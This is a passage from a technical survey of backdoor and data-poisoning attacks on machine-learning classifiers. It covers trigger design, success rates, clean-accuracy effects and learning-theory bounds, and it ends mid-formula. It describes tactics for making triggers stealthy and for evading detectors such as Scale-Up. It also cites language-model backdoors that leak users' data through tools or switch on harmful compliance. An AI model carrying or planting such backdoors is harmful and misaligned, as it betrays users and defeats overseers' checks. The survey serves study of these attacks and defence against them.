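Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, needed neither a stand-in model nor any weakening of the images' own features. Their trigger makes alternate pixels slightly lighter and darker. They chose it by asking which pattern v stands out most from natural variation, measured by v·V⁻¹v, where V is the covariance matrix of clean images. For a trigger of fixed length, the answer would be the lowest-variance direction discussed earlier. Yang and colleagues instead limit the change to each pixel,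 and rather than measure V they assume only that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. The quantity to maximise becomes

c₁ Σ (v_i − v_j)² + c₂ Σ v_i²

where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring pixels, c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, and each v_i lies between −1 and 1. No term in the first sum can exceed 4 and none in the second can exceed 1. A checkerboard reaches both limits everywhere, so it is the best pattern under these assumptions, along with its negative.

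One attack on CIFAR-10 changed 20 of the 50,000 training images, by at most 10/255 of the brightness range at any pixel. Its success rate was 95.7%, compared with 5.2% for an unpoisoned model given the same trigger. Clean accuracy was 94.6%, compared with 94.1% without poison. Under the same limits, the label-consistent attack and *Narcissus* both had success rates below 1%.

A network can learn the trigger from a correctly labelled image even when the image's own features are intact, provided the trigger is distinctive enough. The spam calculation overstates the obstacle for networks, probably because it holds the other weights fixed and uses hinge loss, which reaches zero. Early in training, a network also has not yet learned what a deer looks like.

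A small fraction of a dataset can be a large part of one class. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Yang and colleagues needed 520 poisoned images, 0.4% of the data but 40% of the target class, to reach 83.8% attack success.

They also swapped in other patterns, with the same 20 images and the same limit per pixel:

| Pattern | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random light and dark pixels | 4.2% |
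| Checkerboard with 2 by 2 blocks | 33.9% |
| Horizontal stripes | 58.4% |
| Vertical stripes | 84.0% |
| Pixel checkerboard | 95.7% |
| Computed from measured covariance, all colours | 10.2% |
| Computed from measured covariance, brightness only | 93.5% |

Apart from clipping at black and white, the first five patterns have the same length, so the results are strong evidence that direction matters in a deep network. But the results don't fully match the theory. Horizontal and vertical stripes are equally unusual under the assumed prior, yet their success rates differ by 26 points. The pattern that Yang and colleagues computed with free choice of colour should have been at least as unusual as the brightness-only one, but it nearly failed. This suggests that a network doesn't always readily learn to detect a trigger that is statistically unusual among pixels.

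### Different triggers in training and at test time

In the Adaptive-Blend attack of Qi and colleagues (2023), each poisoned training image contains only part of the blended pattern, and the complete pattern appears at test time. The attacker also adds some images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The aim is to stop the poisoned images from forming an obvious cluster in the network's activations.

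In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Wang, Li and Wong, Adaptive-Blend succeeded 95.4%, 92.7% and 93.6% of the time at poisoning fractions of 5%, 1% and 0.5%, while ordinary blending succeeded 100%, 97.4% and 92.0% of the time. The different trigger therefore brought little or no gain in success, though the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because Adaptive-Blend also uses correctly labelled trigger images, which work against the backdoor.

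Amplifying the same pattern at test time has a clearer benefit. Yang and colleagues, who credit the practice to *Narcissus*, measured the gain for several attacks. In these experiments, strength means the largest change to any pixel, in units of 1/255:

| Attack and dataset | Training strength | Success at training strength | Success with a stronger test trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard, CIFAR-10, 1 image | 10 | 74.4% | 95.9% (at 15) |
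| Checkerboard, CIFAR-10, 20 images | 10 | 95.7% | 99.8% (at 15) |
| Checkerboard, CIFAR-10, 20 images | 4 | 37.5% | 95.9% (at 10) |
| Checkerboard, ImageNet subset, 520 images | 12 | 50.3% | 89.2% (at 24) |
| *Narcissus*, ImageNet subset, 520 images | 16 | 10.3% | 19.2% (at 24) |

The stronger trigger does not work without poisoning. An unpoisoned CIFAR-10 model gave the target label to 5.2% of images at both strength 10 and strength 15. With 20 poisoned images and a test strength of 10, training at strength 4 worked as well as training at strength 10, so the attacker could use a much fainter trigger in training. On the ImageNet subset, however, with a test strength of 24, lowering the training strength from 16 to 12 reduced success from 98.1% to 89.2%.

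Lin and colleagues varied the two strengths independently. In one experiment, they poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 with a square patch and changed its opacity:

| Opacity in training | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at test opacity 0.4 | 19.5% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 91.3% | 53.8% | 15.7% |
| Success at test opacity 1.0 | 25.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A success rate near 10% means the trigger has no effect, apparently because these rates include images already in the target class. At a test opacity of 0.4, success rises and falls with training strength, as Flynn and colleagues predict for linear models. A fully opaque test patch works for every training opacity that the network learned.

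If the attacker can't predict the trigger's opacity at test time, training with a mix of opacities helps. Lin and colleagues measured the lowest success rate across all test opacities. It was 10.6% with the best single training opacity and 92.8% with a mixture of opacities 1.0 and 0.1.

Making the trigger slightly weaker at test time than in training can also help an attacker evade detection. Lowering the trigger's test opacity from 1.0 to 0.7 reduced the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 91.6%, but it also reduced the accuracy of one detector, Scale-Up, from 0.96 to 0.62, where 0.5 is random guessing.

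Enlarging a trigger, unlike making it more opaque, can weaken its effect. Lin and colleagues trained a network on celebrity faces with a patch 8 pixels wide. The network responded to that patch 99.8% of the time, but to a version 24 pixels wide only 34.1% of the time, little more than the rate without a working trigger. Enlarging a patch moves its details to different pixels, which changes the trigger's direction as well as its length, and increasing the length makes a trigger more effective only along the direction the network has learned.

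### Five poisoned images near a boundary

*The Eminence in Shadow*, published at the KDD conference in 2026, reports high success rates with 0.01% of the data poisoned, which is five images on CIFAR-10. The trigger blends a single pattern φ into each image x, giving (1 − α)x + αφ. The attacker optimises φ on a stand-in network so that triggered images from all classes produce nearly the same activations. The paper argues that these activations end up between the classes, where few clean examples counteract a new label, so a handful of poisoned samples can assign the whole region to the target class.

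With convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, attack success rates ranged from 99.4% to 100% for relabelled poison and from 94.3% to 100% for clean-label poison. The main results don't show how often an unpoisoned model gives the target label to the same triggered images. That control is especially important here because the trigger pattern overrides much of the original image even without poisoning. The five poisoned samples may only need to attach the target label to a cluster that the trigger has created, which would explain why so few are enough.

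The paper also offers a guarantee that the probability of failure falls exponentially with the number k of poisoned samples. The proof assumes that

- the classifier is linear in fixed features;
- the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction;
- each poisoned sample moves the weights independently of the others;
- on average, each sample pushes boundary points towards the target label.

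The second assumption does not generally hold for deep networks, and the paper calls it strong. The third is doubtful when all the samples share a trigger. A separate result about where the triggered activations lie assumes without proof that their centre is roughly midway between every pair of classes.

Even if all of this holds, the guarantee is too weak to explain the experiments. It bounds the failure probability by exp(−kμ²/(8B²)), where k is the number of samples, μ is the average push from one sample, and B is the largest possible push. Since μ can't exceed B, the bound is at least exp(−k/8). The best possible guarantee for five samples is therefore a 46% chance of success, and guaranteeing 95% would take at least 24 samples.

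The stated loss of clean accuracy, under 0.5 percentage points, doesn't match the paper's results either. On TinyImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes, accuracy fell by as much as 7.6 points. Ten poisoned images seem unlikely to lower accuracy that much, so differences in training may be partly responsible.

### Placing triggered images where clean ones are rare

Wang, Li and Wong start from the same intuition but derive a formula for each input. Let p(x) be the density of clean images at x, q(x) the density of triggered ones, and c(x) the probability that a clean image at x belongs to the target class. If the victim learns the poisoned data perfectly, it gives the target label the probability

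((1 − ρ) p(x) c(x) + ρ q(x)) / ((1 − ρ) p(x) + ρ q(x))

Suppose ρ is 0.01 and clean images at x never belong to the target class. If clean and triggered images are equally dense at x, the target label gets a probability of 1%. It gets 50% if triggered images are 99 times as dense, and 99% if they are about 9,800 times as dense. The attacker therefore benefits from moving triggered images to places where clean ones are very rare. This also protects clean accuracy, because few clean images fall in the affected region.

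The attack trains one network to generate a perturbation for each picture and another to estimate the ratio of the two densities. The perturbation changes each pixel by at most 4/255. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with 1% poison and 97.8% with 0.5%, and clean accuracy was about 91% in both cases.

A plain BadNets patch was at least as successful at these fractions. DSA's advantage appeared after the victim retrained the network on a small clean dataset with a method called FST. At 1% poison, DSA still succeeded 79.4% of the time, compared with 0% for BadNets and 8.6% for the best of the other attacks. Wang, Li and Wong's explanation is that retraining on clean images does not correct the network in regions where such images hardly occur.

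The derivation assumes a Bayes-optimal victim, which outputs exactly the right probabilities for the poisoned distribution. Real networks have limited data and learn some distinctions better than others, as the failed colour pattern in the checkerboard experiments shows. The formula can't predict how many poisoned samples it takes to backdoor a real network, and neither can the theorem that a trigger of any length eventually works in an unused direction.

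The practical method also includes a small extra term that pushes triggered images towards the target class according to a clean classifier. This makes the perturbation partly a positive trigger. The main comparison doesn't include an unpoisoned model, so it doesn't show how much the perturbation achieves without a backdoor.

### How exact the test trigger must be

Li and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a 3 by 3 black-and-grey square in a fixed position as the trigger. Moving the square by two or three pixels at test time reduced the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the grey pixels also reduced the success rate sharply, but brightening them had no effect.

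When the trigger was a black-and-white version of the square, mirroring the whole picture reduced the success rate to about 1%. Shrinking the picture by four pixels and placing it at a random position on a black background also reduced it to about 1%. The label-consistent attack used a symmetrical trigger, which still worked after mirroring (98.8% success on ResNet-34) but not after shrinking (4.8%).

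Training did unusually little to prepare these networks for a shifted trigger. Li and colleagues cropped the training images at random before adding the trigger, so the square always appeared in the same place. A victim who downloads poisoned images and then crops or flips them during training would move the trigger too. When Li and colleagues randomly flipped and shrank the training images after adding the trigger, the BadNets attack succeeded 100% of the time under both changes.

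Varying the trigger during training also helped when triggered pictures were printed and photographed from near and far. The network trained this way gave the target label, while the ordinary backdoored network gave the true label. This was a demonstration on a few pictures, with no measured success rate. Lin and colleagues used stickers and translucent plastic sheets as physical triggers for networks trained on digital ones. Larger or more opaque triggers worked and weaker ones failed, and success was lower overall than with digital images. The glasses in Chen and colleagues' face-recognition attack worked on different people and from different camera angles.

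How much an alteration matters depends on which part of the trigger it removes. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, so it erases a fine checkerboard. In Yang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a strong blur reduced the attack's success rate from 95.7% to nearly zero, while a weak blur left it at 96.0%. When they switched to 2 by 2 blocks, poisoned 100 images and doubled the trigger's strength at test time, the attack succeeded more than 98% of the time under the strong blur.

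### Triggers the attacker never chose

In 2020, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter reported that poisoned classifiers also respond to triggers the attacker never chose. Anyone with access to such a classifier could construct triggers that worked as well as the original, without having seen the original or the training data.

A trigger found by searching the model can activate a backdoor even when an arbitrary alternative does not, as with the different pair of glasses in the face-recognition experiments. Consider a linear classifier f = w + a u, where w is the clean model's weight vector, u is a unit vector along the attacker's trigger and perpendicular to w, and a is the strength of the backdoor. The attacker's trigger, with length s, raises the score by s a. A random pattern of the same length is nearly perpendicular to f and barely changes the score. A pattern along f raises it by s‖f‖, which is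 at least s a and usually more, so the attacker's trigger is rarely the most effective one. Part of the extra effect comes from w, however, which a clean model also has.

Alternative triggers can also work on a model after a defence has been applied to it. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense Through Re-Activation Attack* reports that backdoors often remain dormant in defended models. The original trigger no longer works on these models, but adding a tiny, carefully computed change to it reactivates the backdoor. An attacker can find that change by querying the defended model, or by computing it on a different model and then using it on the defended one.

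## What the backdoor does to clean inputs

An attacker wants the model's owner to notice nothing, so the poisoned model should give normal results on clean inputs (those without the trigger). "Normal" can mean three things. The model may give the same output as an unpoisoned model on every clean input. It may give different outputs on some clean inputs but make about as many errors overall. Or it may make more errors, but too few extra errors for a test set to reveal.

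Two models with equal accuracy can still give different outputs. If two spam filters each misjudge 5 of the same 100 messages, they may misjudge the same five or disagree on as many as ten. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, uses the term "side-effect inputs" for trigger-free inputs on which a backdoored model and a benign one differ.

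### Linear models with an unused direction

For linear models, Peinemann and colleagues prove that there are no side-effect inputs if the trigger lies in an unused direction u. The main steps of the proof appeared in the worked example with the odd character. There, the learner chose the w in f = w + a u from the clean messages alone, and it set a to zero without the poisoned sample. The clean classifier is therefore w, and the poisoned one is w + a u with the same w. On a clean input u·x = 0, so the poisoned classifier's score is w·x + a u·x = w·x, the same as the clean classifier's. The argument for regression differs only in the loss.

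To check this, Peinemann and colleagues added a feature to their datasets and set it to zero in every clean sample. They then compared the clean and poisoned models' predictions on 100 random test samples, to two decimal places. The total difference was zero for every linear classifier and regressor. Training software therefore gets close enough to the exact optimum for the theorem to hold in practice, although this comparison could have missed differences below about 0.01.

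The trigger direction has to be unused in later clean inputs as well as in the training data. If the trigger character has a weight of 0.5, a legitimate message that happens to contain it once scores 0.5 higher than it should. Directions that are unused only in the training data are easy to find. A thousand training images with 3,072 numbers each leave at least 2,072 directions unused, but new images will have some component along most of them.

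The theorem also assumes a classifier without an intercept, a constant that many classifiers add to every score. The poisoned sample would pull on that constant too, which would change the scores of clean inputs. With hinge loss and an intercept of b₀, the pull is (1 − b₀)/r² once the poisoned sample scores 1, compared with C for a clean sample on the wrong side of the boundary. A long poisoned sample therefore barely moves the intercept.

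### A bound on the average error

When the clean data do vary along the trigger, Peinemann and colleagues have only a bound on the average. They imagine each training sample as a random draw that is clean with probability 1 − 1/n and the poisoned sample with probability 1/n. As before, E_clean and E_mix are the poisoned model's expected errors on clean inputs and on the mixture. Then

E_clean ≤ E_mix / (1 − 1/n)

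Clean inputs make up a share 1 − 1/n of the mixture and errors can't be negative, so E_mix is at least 1 − 1/n times the error on clean inputs. The ideal predictors for the clean data and the mixture differ only at x_p, and a clean input drawn from a continuous distribution equals x_p with probability zero. The more general bound by Wang and colleagues needs an extra term for overlap because their poisoned samples are spread out and can resemble clean ones.

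For a thousand samples, the factor is 1.001. Both sides of the inequality describe the poisoned model, so a factor this close to 1 doesn't show that the attack does almost no harm. If the poison raised the error on clean inputs from 0.05 to 0.30, the error on the mixture would rise to at least 0.2997, and the bound would still hold. Concluding that the attack is harmless also requires assuming that the learner does about as well on the poisoned data as it would have done on clean data. That assumption is plausible for one poisoned sample among thousands, but it is most of what a user would want proved.

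Peinemann and colleagues acknowledge another problem with the random draws. With n draws and a probability of 1/n each, the training set contains no poisoned sample about 37% of the time, whereas the theorems on attack success assume that it contains one. The average in the bound therefore includes many models trained without poison. Restricting the average to training sets that contain poison weakens the factor from 1.001 to about 1.58, because those sets account for only 63% of the average. They instead suggest raising the probability to k/n for a small k. With k = 3, at least one poisoned sample is present 95% of the time, and the factor becomes 1/(1 − 3/n).

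### How far a single score moves

A rough estimate shows how much the backdoor can change the score of a single clean input. Once the poisoned sample r u scores 1, the linear classifier's weight along u is 1/r. A clean input of length at most R, whose cosine with u is at most τ, has a component of at most τR along u, so this weight moves its score by at most about τR/r. Only inputs that scored closer to zero than this before poisoning can change label.

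The theorem on attack success requires r to exceed nτR, so the shift is below 1/n. The poison that does the least damage to clean inputs is therefore very long, and a length check would catch it. With a more realistic r = R, the estimated shift is τ, which is 0.157 in the earlier example with 784 dimensions and 0.56 on Spambase.

This estimate ignores that the learner may readjust its other weights and that the clean classifier f usually already has some weight along a random direction. If that weight is negative, training also has to cancel it, which typically adds about ‖f‖R/d to the shift. If ‖f‖R is 10, the added shift is 0.013 in 784 dimensions but 0.18 in Spambase's 57.

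In their experiments with random directions, Peinemann and colleagues report no significant increase in error overall but "a modest drop" in performance in some cases. In their introduction, they say these experiments showed no observable degradation, which is slightly too strong.

### Why stronger training triggers leave clean accuracy higher

When the attacker poisons many samples, the backdoor's effect on clean inputs depends heavily on the training strength r. Flynn and colleagues find that clean accuracy keeps rising with r, even after a fixed test trigger starts to become less effective.

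At r = 0, the poisoned samples are ordinary members of class −1 with the wrong label, so each one cancels the influence of a correctly labelled sample. As r grows, the model can increasingly fit the poisoned samples through its weight on the trigger and use its other weights to fit the clean data.

For squared loss, the formulas given earlier show the size of this recovery. As before, b is the average score of a clean sample from class +1, and M stands for the product τm in those formulas. (Their τ is unrelated to the cosine above.) As r goes from zero to infinity, b rises from

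(1 − 2ρ)M / (1 + M) to (1 − ρ)M / (1 + (1 − ρ)M)

With M = 1 and a fifth of the data poisoned, b rises from 0.30 to 0.44, compared with 0.50 without any attack. The upper limit of b is the value the model would reach without the poisoned samples, so a strong trigger undoes the damage from the wrong labels but doesn't improve on a clean model.

A larger b does not automatically mean higher accuracy. Clean accuracy is Φ(b/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and doubling every weight doubles both b and σ. With unlimited data, the label noise at r = 0 would shrink the weights without changing their direction, and accuracy would stay the same. With limited data, the learned weights also contain random errors, which add a noise term ζ to the variance of the scores:

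σ² = k b² + v a² + ζ

Here a is the weight on the trigger, v is the variance of the clean data along it, and k depends on how much the clean data vary along the difference between the classes. (This form assumes that both directions are eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, but Flynn and colleagues derive a similar one without that assumption.) Because ζ doesn't shrink in proportion to b², a smaller b weakens the signal relative to the noise and lowers accuracy.

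Flynn and colleagues calculated these parts for logistic regression on the airplanes and automobiles in CIFAR-10, with 5% of the data poisoned. The clean signal accounted for 79.93% of the variance, the noise term for 19.67%, and the trigger for under half a percent. With this split, a 10% fall in b would lower b/σ by about 2.3%, which would reduce an accuracy of 84.1% to about 83.6%. The real effect of a weak trigger is probably somewhat larger, because ζ also depends on how badly the model fits its training samples, and mislabelled samples are hard to fit when their trigger is weak.

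Clean accuracy also rose with r in the experiments, for both logistic regression and ResNet-18. An attacker whose test trigger is limited therefore faces a trade-off, because the training strength that makes the attack most effective is lower than the one that hides it best.

### Measured changes in clean accuracy

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared backdoor poison with wrong labels alone. They trained three kinds of classifier on 8,000 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In the backdoor attack, they put a white 3 by 3 square on some images and relabelled them as class 0. In the other attack, they gave random wrong labels to the same number of unmarked images. The table shows the loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, with 20% of the data poisoned:

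| Dataset and model | Accuracy without poison | Loss from wrong labels alone | Loss from backdoor poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 7.05 | 0.25 |
| MNIST, linear support vector machine | 84.00% | 4.95 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 5.00 | 0.95 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear support vector machine | 76.65% | 6.00 | 3.30 |
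| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The linear models lost much less accuracy when the mislabelled images carried a clear mark, as the explanation by Flynn and colleagues predicts. The comparison isn't exact, because the wrong labels were random in one attack and always the same in the other. Khan and Abusaqer also tried poisoning 5% and 10% of the data. In 16 of their 18 backdoor experiments, clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, if at all, while the attack success rate was never below 96.67%.

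Most of these changes are too small to interpret. The test sets had 2,000 images, so the three gains in accuracy amount to one, one and three images. At an accuracy of 90%, the standard error of a score from 2,000 images is about 0.7 points. The loss of 3.3 points amounts to 66 images and is probably real, although each experiment used only one random seed.

Accuracy can fall much further if the model learns the trigger poorly. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) describes face-recognition models trained on photographs of people wearing real objects as triggers. A backdoored ResNet50 had a clean accuracy of 100% when the trigger was a bandana on the face, but 66% when the bandana was around the neck, where the model made little use of it. The paper attributes the drop to the model linking the target label to facial features in the poisoned photographs,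 and then misclassifying clean photographs with similar features. Its errors on clean photographs did tend towards the target label. The attack success rate with the neck bandana was still 88%, but a model that gives the target label to many clean faces will have a high success rate even if the trigger has no effect.

### Clean inputs that set off the backdoor

Even a perfectly learned trigger causes errors if it occurs naturally. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026), on classifiers of molecules, states a simple bound for an idealised backdoor that gives the target label whenever the trigger is present and otherwise behaves exactly like a clean model:

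clean error with backdoor ≤ clean error without it + Pr[trigger present and y ≠ t]

If the trigger is absent, the backdoored model agrees with the clean one. If the trigger is present and the true label is the target, the backdoored model is right. So the backdoor can add errors only on inputs that contain the trigger and have a different true label. If 0.2% of all incoming mail is spam that happens to contain the trigger character, the backdoor adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the filter's error rate. This bound excludes any damage the poison does to the rest of the model, which is the label-noise effect.

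Natural triggers are a serious problem for attackers who can change labels but not images. They have to use a feature that some images already have, such as a background colour, and relabel those images. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* that ordinary test images will contain the feature too. Earlier attacks of this type often lowered clean accuracy by more than 8 percentage points, averaged over six datasets, to reach a success rate of just 50%.

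One attack with a natural trigger uses a generative network to find a variation within each class that is easy to tell apart from the rest, and relabels only the images that show it most clearly. On CIFAR-10, relabelling 0.5% of the images outside the target class gave a success rate of 97.9% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point, so even a natural trigger doesn't have to cause a visible drop.

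Models also respond to things that resemble the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* reports tests with 26 everyday accessories, including hats, scarves and headbands. More than half of them set off the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. The average rate for sunglasses was only 20%, because three people in the training photographs wore ordinary glasses, which taught the model that glasses alone don't mean the target label. When the researchers removed those three people and retrained the models, all 15 other pairs of sunglasses they tested set off the backdoor every time. An attacker can supply such counterexamples deliberately. Adding correctly labelled photographs of people in five other bandanas greatly reduced the false activations but did not eliminate them.

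Adding words to a trigger can make it less likely to set off the backdoor by accident. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a language model leak a user's data through its tools. On 5,000 ordinary queries, one-word triggers set it off 0.8% to 1.2% of the time, depending on the model. The rate fell to 0.2% or 0.3% with two words and 0.1% with five. Even the lowest rate would mean a thousand accidental leaks in a million queries, any of which might alert the owner.

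Other language-model experiments had lower rates but smaller samples. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), most of the backdoored models never gave the target output on 100 clean prompts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The highest rate was 18%, in a model backdoored to comply with harmful requests, and the paper attributes this to the model's own tendency to comply with them. The rate of target outputs on clean inputs should therefore be compared with an unpoisoned model's, as the attack success rate should.

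### What a normal test score can tell a user

A normal score on clean test inputs is good evidence that the model will work normally in ordinary use, as long as those inputs resemble the ones it will receive later. A backdoor, if there is one, will rarely affect such inputs. A normal score also makes some crude attacks less likely, such as those that add many wrong labels or use a trigger the model failed to learn.

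A model's accuracy on clean inputs is very weak evidence of whether it has a backdoor. Suppose that one model in 100 has a backdoor, and that 90% of backdoored models and 99% of clean models pass an accuracy check. Passing the check lowers the probability of a backdoor only from 1% to 0.9%. Failing it raises the probability to about 9%, so a model that fails is still far more likely to be clean.

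A larger test set does little to reveal a backdoor, because ordinary inputs almost never contain a well-chosen trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a language model that answers factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, unless the prompt begins with a certain two-word phrase. Its accuracy without the phrase is about 88%, the same as before the attack, so a tester would have to guess the phrase to see anything unusual. Inputs that contain something close to the trigger may not reveal the backdoor either, since the backdoored language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) stayed accurate on them.

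Scoring each class separately gives more information. In one experiment by Xu and colleagues, an earlier label-only attack left a model with an average precision of 91.8% over all types of object in a set of photographs, but only 74.8% for the type whose labels the attacker had changed. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) reports a more extreme case, though it came from an attempt to remove a backdoor rather than from poisoning. Overall accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 equally common classes, rose by 0.72 points while accuracy on one class fell by about 25. A loss of that size in one class lowers overall accuracy by only a quarter of a point. It is also a warning sign if most errors produce the same wrong label, as with the bandana around the neck.

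The test data can also be poisoned. If the company with the spam filter sets aside part of its collected mail for testing, some of the attacker's messages will probably end up there, still labelled "not spam". A backdoored filter will classify those messages as "not spam" where a clean filter would not, so the backdoor slightly raises the test score.

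## When a backdoor can be planted and how many samples it takes

The attacks described so far each use a particular kind of model and trigger. Manoj and Blum ask which learning problems allow a backdoor at all. They find that this depends on how much the models in a class can still differ once they fit the clean data.

The analysis assumes two labels and a true classifier h* that labels every input correctly and belongs to H, the class of classifiers the learner searches. The learner may return any member of H with zero training error. In this dirty-label attack, the attacker takes m random inputs from the non-target class, patches them, and adds them to the training data with the target label t.

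A patch must preserve the true label, meaning that h*(patch(x)) = h*(x) with probability 1 over clean inputs x. If h* is linear with weights w*, a patch can do this by adding any vector that is perpendicular to w* or shorter than the margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest clean input.

### Memorization capacity

H memorizes k non-empty, disjoint sets of inputs on top of h* if, for every way of assigning one label to each set, H contains a classifier that gives the sets those labels and agrees with h* on clean data with probability 1. The memorization capacity is the largest k for which such sets exist.

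Suppose a spam filter reduces each message to two numbers. The first, x₁, measures how legitimate the words look. It lies between 1 and 3 for legitimate mail and between −3 and −1 for spam. The second, x₂, counts occurrences of an unusual character and is zero in all clean mail. The true classifier has weights (1, 0).

Adding one odd character to every possible spam message produces the points (x₁, 1) with x₁ between −3 and −1. A classifier with weights (1, 0) labels all these points "spam". One with weights (1, 4) labels them all "not spam", because the lowest score is −3 + 4 = 1. Both classifiers treat clean mail identically, so the capacity is at least 1.

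It is also no more than 1. A classifier that labels clean mail correctly must have a positive first weight, so only the ratio of the second weight to the first matters. As that ratio rises, the label of any given point changes at most once. Two points can therefore receive at most three of the four possible combinations of labels.

In general, the capacity can't exceed the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that H can label in every possible way. This is because H can label points in every possible way if we pick one from each memorized set. For linear classifiers with an intercept and d inputs, the VC dimension is d + 1.

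For a backdoor, a set of inputs counts only if the attacker can produce it by applying a permitted patch to all non-target inputs. If the mail server strips odd characters from incoming messages, the filter still has spare capacity, but a trigger made of those characters can't use it.

### The existence and impossibility theorems

Manoj and Blum prove that an attack exists if the capacity over these reachable sets is at least 1. In that case, some classifier in H fits both the clean and the poisoned data perfectly, so the learner will return one that does. By a standard result in learning theory, a classifier with zero error on enough random samples will rarely err on new samples of the same kind. This applies to the clean and poisoned samples separately, so with enough of each, the classifier has both high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate.

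With a capacity of k, the attacker can plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target label.

A second theorem is that no attack can succeed if the capacity is zero. Suppose one succeeded, and let X be the set of patched non-target inputs. If clean inputs fall in X with positive probability, the backdoor harms clean accuracy. The patch preserves true labels, so a classifier that gives t to nearly all of X is wrong on a fixed share of clean inputs, however large the training set. If clean inputs fall in X with probability zero, h* gives X one label and the backdoored classifier gives it the other label, while both agree on clean data. H therefore memorizes X, so the capacity is not zero.

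The last step has a gap when the data are unbounded, because it requires a classifier that assigns t to all of X, and a successful attack only provides classifiers that assign t to nearly all of X. If x₁ could be arbitrarily negative in the spam example, no single weight on the odd character would flip every patched message, and the capacity over reachable sets would be zero. But a large enough weight would flip 99% of them, a larger one would flip 99.9%, and by another theorem in the same paper, this attack succeeds. The impossibility theorem therefore requires either bounded data or a definition of memorization that ignores a negligible part of each set.

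The theorem's definition of success is also strict because it requires the loss to shrink to zero. If clean inputs rarely fall in X, as with a trigger that seldom occurs naturally, the backdoor lowers clean accuracy only slightly. That still counts as a failure, though few attackers would object to such a small drop in accuracy.

### Three learning problems

The spam example is a special case of a general result for linear classifiers. Suppose the clean data are bounded, have a positive margin and lie in an s-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, and the attacker may add any vector. The capacity is then at least d − s, because the classifier can give each unused direction its own weight without changing its output on clean inputs. For example, if the clean images span 600 of 784 dimensions, an attacker could plant at least 184 separate backdoors.

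Manoj and Blum also show that the attacker doesn't need to know which directions are unused. A random vector of length 1 usually works as the patch if d is at least a constant times s ln(s/δ)/γ², where γ is the margin and δ the allowed probability of failure. The part of the vector inside the data's subspace typically has length √(s/d), and it must be shorter than the margin so that the patch doesn't change the true label. With s = 10, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 6,900 dimensions, times the constant.

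The capacity is zero for linear classifiers without an intercept when the clean data fill a convex body, such as a ball, and every small region inside it has positive probability. A second linear classifier that agreed with h* on almost all clean data would have to agree with it everywhere inside the body, because any disagreement there would extend to a region with positive probability. Any non-target point in the body that it gave the target label would therefore lie on the surface. A straight line from that point to a point inside the target region first passes through the interior of the non-target region. The second classifier would give the target label at both ends and, because it is linear, all along the line, which contradicts its agreement with h* in the interior.

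Spare capacity can also exist when clean data fill the whole input space. Suppose inputs are single numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label changes s times between those endpoints. If the learner's class allows d changes, the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down, because relabelling one isolated point takes two extra changes. (The paper gives the condition as s ≤ d + 2, but the bound reaches 1 only if d is at least s + 2.) A single point has probability zero, so relabelling it does not reduce clean accuracy. However, the attacker's patch would have to turn every non-target input into exactly that number, which amounts to replacing the input.

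### How one poisoned sample can work when the capacity is zero

The one-sample theorem in Peinemann and colleagues applies to any clean data whose vectors have bounded length, including data that fill a ball. Manoj and Blum prove that a linear classifier on data that fill a ball has no capacity for a backdoor. Both results can hold because the two papers allow different patches and define success differently.

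For example, suppose the clean data fill a disc of radius 1 evenly, the true label is the sign of x₁, and the trigger adds s to x₂. To respond to the trigger, a linear classifier has to tilt its boundary by an angle θ, which changes its predictions on a fraction θ/180° of clean inputs. The tilt puts every triggered input in the same class if s sin θ is at least 1. This takes a tilt of 5.7° for s = 10, which changes 3.2% of clean predictions, and 0.57° for s = 100, which changes 0.32%.

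The harm to clean inputs never reaches zero, so the capacity stays at zero even for very long triggers. But the attacker can make the harm as small as they like if patched inputs may leave the disc, which Peinemann and colleagues allow. The convex-body example keeps every input inside the body.

Manoj and Blum also require that some classifier fit the poisoned training set perfectly, while Peinemann and colleagues' learner minimises a total loss and can accept a few errors. With 10,000 clean samples, a tilt of 0.57 degrees would misclassify about 32, so this attack fails under Manoj and Blum's requirement. Peinemann and colleagues also don't require the patch to preserve true labels, and a long step in a random direction would usually carry many inputs across the true boundary.

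The impossibility result therefore matters most for systems that reject inputs outside the normal range. It doesn't apply to the Gaussian classes that Flynn and colleagues use, because those classes overlap and no classifier can label every input correctly.

### How many samples each theory requires

For a capacity of at least 1, the existence theorem guarantees success when the number of poisoned samples is at least a constant times

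(VC + ln(1/δ)) / ε

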